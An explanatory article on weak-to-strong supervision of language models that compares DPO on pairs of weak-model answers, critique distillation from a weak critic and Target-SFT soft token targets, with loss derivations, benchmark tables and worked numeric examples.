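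The drop on AlpacaEval 2 is hard to interpret because style as well as content affects the judge's ratings. The benchmark corrects for length but not for layout or tone, so a student that copied the style of a 2023 chatbot could score lower without knowing any less. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about a quarter of the total loss from SFT, but the average of the other seven benchmarks still falls from 69.4 to 62.8. MATH and MMLU are scored against fixed answers, so a judge's style preferences can't explain the losses there. Those losses could come from copied mistakes or from a worse way of reasoning, and the scores don't separate the two.

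SFT itself may also do some harm. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on its own answers to a different set of prompts, and its average fell by 1.2 points.

### Features that cancel and features that grow

Written out in full, the DPO loss for a prompt x with a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(c | x) / p₀(c | x)) − log(p(r | x) / p₀(r | x))])

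Here p is the student's current probability for the whole answer, and p₀ is its probability before training. Apart from a positive factor, each update follows the gradient of log p(c | x) minus the gradient of log p(r | x), where c is the chosen answer and r the rejected one. SFT on the chosen answer would follow the first gradient alone. Subtracting the second removes whatever the two answers have in common.

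If both answers open with "Great question!", its effect cancels exactly, because the tokens and the text before them are the same in both. A closing "I hope this helps!" follows different text in each answer, so its effect cancels only approximately.

When a habit appears in only some answers, the result depends on how often each weak model has it. Suppose the student uses a list in 50% of its answers, the better weak model in 80% and the worse one in 78%. At the start of SFT on the better model's answers, the average gradient on the student's score for "use a list" is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. With pairs, it is (0.80 − 0.50) − (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.02 before DPO's scaling factor, because the student's own rate cancels and leaves only the difference between the two weak models.

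If the worse model uses lists in only 40% of its answers, that difference is 0.40, larger than the gradient from SFT. If the two models choose independently, 48% of pairs have a list only in the better answer and 8% have one only in the worse answer, a ratio of 6. The DPO loss is then lowest when the student's odds of using a list have grown by a factor of 6^(1/β), which is about 60 million at β = 0.1, a common setting. Training ends long before the odds grow that much, but DPO can still exaggerate a stylistic difference within the pairs, as it did in the experiment with bold headings.

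A developer could reduce this risk by making the two answers similar in form. For future work, Geng and colleagues suggest producing such pairs cheaply by having people lightly edit weak answers or by deliberately corrupting existing texts. If an editor corrected only the claim about the metal spoon's temperature and kept the greeting, list and hedges, most of the style would cancel out, leaving the correction.

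### Replacing GPT-4o with a difference in size

In the UltraFeedback experiment the answers were weak, but GPT-4 had ranked them. Geng and colleagues also ran a larger test, based on Tülu 3, without a strong judge. For the original Tülu 3 data, models with up to 72 billion parameters had answered about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o had scored the answers at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but paired the answers of one small model with those of the next smaller model in its family, always labelling the larger model's answer as better. GPT-4o agreed with these labels 80.5% of the time.

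The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference tuning. The last column, which isn't in the paper, leaves out AlpacaEval 2:

| Preference data | Preferred model's average | Student's average, 11 tests | Student's average, 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 57.2 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 64.7 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 66.1 |
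| Original Tülu 3 data | n/a | 63.0 | 66.1 |

The best small pair roughly matched the original data. It scored 0.4 points higher, but this lead means little because the researchers also chose the best of five training runs, and almost all of it comes from AlpacaEval 2. With this pair, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.2 to 36.1, which accounts for about a third of the total improvement. Some of that rise could be due to a change in style that the judge scored more highly.

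One of the preferred models, Qwen 3B, was stronger than the student on MATH, scoring 63.1 to the student's 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 is not surprising. The Llama pair gives clearer evidence that a student can learn from weaker models. On GSM8K, the larger Llama scored 75.7 and the smaller one 44.4, yet the student improved from 76.0 to 81.5. On MMLU, the larger Llama scored 62.9, and the student improved from 66.1 to 68.8.

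Two printed pairs of responses suggest what the student could learn. In one, a pupil brings 30 cupcakes to school on a day when her class has 24 children, including her, and two adults. Qwen 3B correctly answers that four are left, while Qwen 1.5B leaves out the adults and answers six. In the other, both models correctly answer "Yes" when asked whether a man who haggles over a used car is thrifty, but only the larger one gives a reason. Amplifying this difference in form isn't necessarily a fault, because it could encourage the student to explain its answers.

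To find out how large the quality gap had to be, the researchers trained the student on answers from all 21 pairs of models in the Qwen 2.5 family. GPT-4o rated each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the gap between the two models' ratings grew to about 0.55 points, but wider gaps brought no further benefit. Training the student to prefer Qwen 3B's answers over a smaller model's helped more than SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers.

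The student got worse with two pairs, in which it was trained to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model. During this training, the student's probabilities for both answers fell. The DPO loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 15, the loss is the same as if the chosen answer's had risen by 10 and the rejected answer's had not changed. The lost probability goes to text that is in neither answer. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most harm when both answers are much better than the student's own, since training then makes good answers less likely.

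### Two weak teachers and a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also proved, for a simple kind of classifier, that a student can improve by preferring a weak teacher's answers over a weaker teacher's. Each question is a vector of d coordinates drawn from a normal distribution, and its correct answer depends on which side of a fixed plane it falls. The student and both teachers are directions in the same space, and the ideal direction is perpendicular to the plane. A model's accuracy is 1 − θ/180°, where θ is its angle from the ideal direction. A student with 80% accuracy is therefore 36° off, a teacher with 70% accuracy is 54° off, and a teacher with 60% accuracy is 72° off.

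The theorem uses a simpler loss than DPO, −[log p(c | x) − log p(r | x)], where c and r are the labels from the better and the worse teacher. Questions on which the teachers agree have no effect, whether they are both right or both wrong. On average, each update moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. Training can improve the student if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

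The α's are the cosines of the three angles, for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's error.

In the example, the left side is (0.59 − 0.31) × (1 − 0.65), or about 0.10. The right side is usually smaller when d is large, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs with these accuracies satisfy the condition. The theorem also requires a small learning rate and a suitable stopping point.

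The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If all three errors are at right angles and the gradients are exact, this student can reach at most about 80.2%, and with unlimited training it would end up at 57%, worse than either teacher. If the two teachers err in the same direction, the student can reach about 87%, because most of their error cancels. Two models from one family may well share many mistakes, which could help explain why the Qwen and Llama pairs worked, but Geng and colleagues did not measure this.

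The condition can fail when the better teacher shares the student's mistakes and the worse teacher doesn't, because training then reinforces those mistakes. The theorem assumes that the teachers' errors are drawn at random, which makes this unlikely, but real language models may not meet that assumption because their training data is similar.

### Criticism from a weak model

A person who couldn't write a proof may still notice that it skips a case. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by having a weak model comment on a strong model's answers instead of writing its own. In the first test, which involved no training, the strong model answered a question, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it.

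Phi-4-14B had Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, as its critic on GPQA Diamond and IFEval. On 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B had Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40% of them itself. The table gives the percentage of questions with at least one correct answer in 1 or 16 attempts:

| Test | 1 attempt, alone | 1 attempt, with critique | 16 attempts, alone | 16 attempts, with critique |
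|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

The gain on GPQA Diamond with one attempt is only 1.5 points. The larger gain with 16 attempts may come partly from the strong model varying its answers more between attempts. GPQA has four options per question, so random guessing would pick the correct one at least once in 16 attempts about 99% of the time.

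The strong model did better with good critiques than it did alone, but worse with misleading ones. For each question, the researchers picked one critique and reused it with all of the strong model's first answers. The "best" critique had previously turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where such critiques existed. With four attempts on GPQA Diamond, the strong model found a correct answer to 80.3% of questions with the best critiques, 74.7% alone, and 68.2% with the worst.

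The result was different on IFEval, where even the worst critiques raised the score from 77.8 to 88.0 with 16 attempts. Much of that gain may come from the chance to revise, regardless of what the critique says. Having the strong model revise its answer without any critique would settle this, but the experiment did not include that control.

### Training on the effect of a critique

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to do without the critic, using a method they call on-policy critique distillation. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in its current state:

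1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question.
2. The weak model criticises each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer with the critique in its prompt.
4. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness.
5. They run the strong model over its original answer twice, once with the critique in the prompt and once without, and train the version without the critique to match the other's probabilities.
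6. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The loss for an original answer y is the sum, over its tokens, of a KL divergence:

loss = Σ KL(p(next token | x, y so far) ‖ p(next token | x, critique, y so far))

Only the first distribution changes during an update.

Suppose the strong model had claimed that the metal spoon is colder than the room, and the critique was "Check whether the two spoons really differ in temperature." After "the metal spoon is", the model might give "colder" a probability of 0.7 without the critique and 0.2 with it. If all other words count as one alternative, the divergence at that token is 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.8), or about 0.58. If the critique doesn't affect the model's predictions for a greeting, the divergence there is zero. Training therefore concentrates on the points where the critique changes the strong model's predictions.

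The student never trains to reproduce anything the weak model wrote, and the revised answer is used only to test the critique. The supervisor's preferences could still affect the student's style. If a critique recommended more caution or clearer headings, it would make hedges and headings more likely, and training would make that change permanent. A strong model may also drift towards the style of any text in its prompt, which was the intended effect in refinement. Jin and colleagues measured accuracy and compliance with instructions, so the size of either effect is unknown.

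Phi-4-14B was trained on 2,500 prompts with a critic based on Phi-4-mini. Its average score on IFEval rose from 61.6 to a peak of 68.7 and was still there at the end of training. The results for scientific reasoning were weaker. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 129 GPQA questions, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as its critic, and tested on 121 others. Its average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after the sixth pass, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose from 70.2% to a peak of 76.9%, but that peak came at the end of training, when average accuracy had lost most of its gain, so quoting both peaks overstates how well any single version of the model performed.

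Jin and colleagues also didn't train a student on the weak model's own answers from the same data, so their results don't show how much better criticism is than imitation. They motivate their method with tasks that have no reliable labels, but its fourth step needs an answer key or, for IFEval-style instructions, a script to check the revised answer.

### Softer targets for each token

A developer who has only finished texts from the weak model can change what the student learns from each token. SFT trains the student towards a target that gives the demonstration's next token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, by Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), proposes a less rigid target:

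target = γ × (the demonstrated token) + (1 − γ) × (a distribution over plausible tokens)

In their method, Target-SFT, γ is the probability that the student already gives the demonstrated token. The second distribution blends the student's predictions with those of a teacher model:

blend(token) ∝ student(token)^(1 − η) × teacher(token)^η

The setting η controls the teacher's influence. If the student gives a demonstrated opening a probability of 0.2 and the blend gives it 0.3, the target for that opening is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and the other 0.56 goes to alternatives. If the student already gave the opening 0.95, the target would be close to the 1 used in ordinary SFT.

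Xie and colleagues compared this with three other methods. Weighted SFT multiplies the usual loss at each token by the student's probability for that token and has no teacher. Distillation trains mostly on the teacher's probabilities, with a fixed weight. These are average accuracies in four of the ten settings they tried:

| Student and training data | Untouched | SFT | Weighted SFT | Distillation | Target-SFT |
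|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 14.9 | 16.7 | 32.9 | 30.8 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenR1 (mathematics) | 15.8 | 40.6 | 32.2 | 47.4 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical reasoning | 48.5 | 40.4 | 47.4 | 50.2 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical reasoning | 22.6 | 47.4 | 38.6 | 41.9 | 47.7 |

Target-SFT had the highest average in all ten settings, though its lead over ordinary SFT in the last row is negligible. In the third row, ordinary SFT made the student worse than before training, while Target-SFT improved it.

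None of the teachers was weaker than its student. Most were instruction-tuned versions of the student model, and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student had a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The OpenR1 solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. The results show that softer targets can help when the demonstrations are good, but they don't show that softer targets protect a strong student from a weak supervisor.

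The paper's examples suggest that the method weakens the imitation of wording. In three printed solutions, both student and teacher gave a low probability to 178 of the 1,862 demonstrated tokens. These were mostly list numbers and connecting words such as "First", "Thus" and "Therefore". Another 37 tokens were unlikely for the student but likely for the teacher, so the teacher's share of the target strengthened the training on them. De la Fuente and Conmy used a cruder version of the same idea when they ignored the 5% of tokens to which their student gave the lowest probability.

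Weaker imitation at the start doesn't always mean less imitation in the end. Take the invented supervisor that opens a random 60% of its demonstrations with a hedge, and a student that initially does so 20% of the time. Ordinary SFT starts with an average gradient of 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 and settles at 60%. For a student with a current rate p, the average gradient in weighted SFT is

p × (1 − p) × (2 × 0.6 − 1)

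The gradient is only 0.032 at the start, so the student learns the hedge much more slowly. But it stays positive all the way to p = 1, so with enough training the student would hedge every time. If the supervisor hedged in 40% of its demonstrations, the gradient would be negative and the student would stop hedging. Weighted SFT builds a majority vote into the model's weights, so the effect remains even when the model samples at temperature 1.

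A fixed teacher prevents this. In weak-to-strong training the natural choice would be the untouched student, an arrangement that Xie and colleagues did not test. With η at 0.5, the same calculation gives a final level of

odds of hedging = (supervisor's odds)² × (untouched student's odds)

For the invented supervisor, the odds are 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.56, a rate of 36%. A false claim that the supervisor makes 80% of the time and the untouched student makes 1% of the time would settle at about 14%. The method would therefore protect high-confidence knowledge more than style, because a strong model rarely assigns such extreme probabilities to ways of opening an answer. If a habit appeared in every one of the supervisor's demonstrations, its odds would be infinite and the student would eventually learn it anyway.

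### What each method depends on

| Method | What the weak model supplies | What has to be reliable | How style can still reach the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Two answers of unequal quality | Which answer is better on average | The better answers differ in form from the worse ones |
| Critique distillation | Criticism of the student's answers | The check that a critique helped | The critiques recommend changes of form |
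| Target-SFT | Full demonstrations | The student's own probabilities | The student already finds the habit fairly likely |

Preference pairs have the best evidence of working with weak supervisors, and they require the least from the developer, who needs only a reason to think that one source is usually better than another, not an answer key or a strong judge. For models in one family, size provides that reason, though not for every quality. The larger Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, and the student's resistance to jailbreaks fell. Human supervisors can't be ranked by model size, but a developer could pair a first draft with its corrected version, provided the corrections are usually improvements.

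Critique distillation suits a supervisor that can spot a problem but not fix it. The filter requires the developer to check the revised answers, but a developer who can do that could also reward the student directly with reinforcement learning or train it on its own correct revisions. The method therefore needs to be compared with those alternatives. If no one can check the answers, misleading critiques would get through the filter.

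Target-SFT needs no judgment of quality, but it assumes that tokens to which the student assigns low probability are less worth learning. This assumption hurt Llama-3.1-8B in medicine when it was trained without a teacher, where it scored 38.6 with weighted SFT and 47.4 with ordinary SFT. The low probabilities there probably reflected missing knowledge more than flawed demonstrations. The assumption should hold better in weak-to-strong training, because a strong student is more likely to be right when it disagrees with a weak supervisor. It would still keep the student from learning the occasional fact that only the supervisor has learned.
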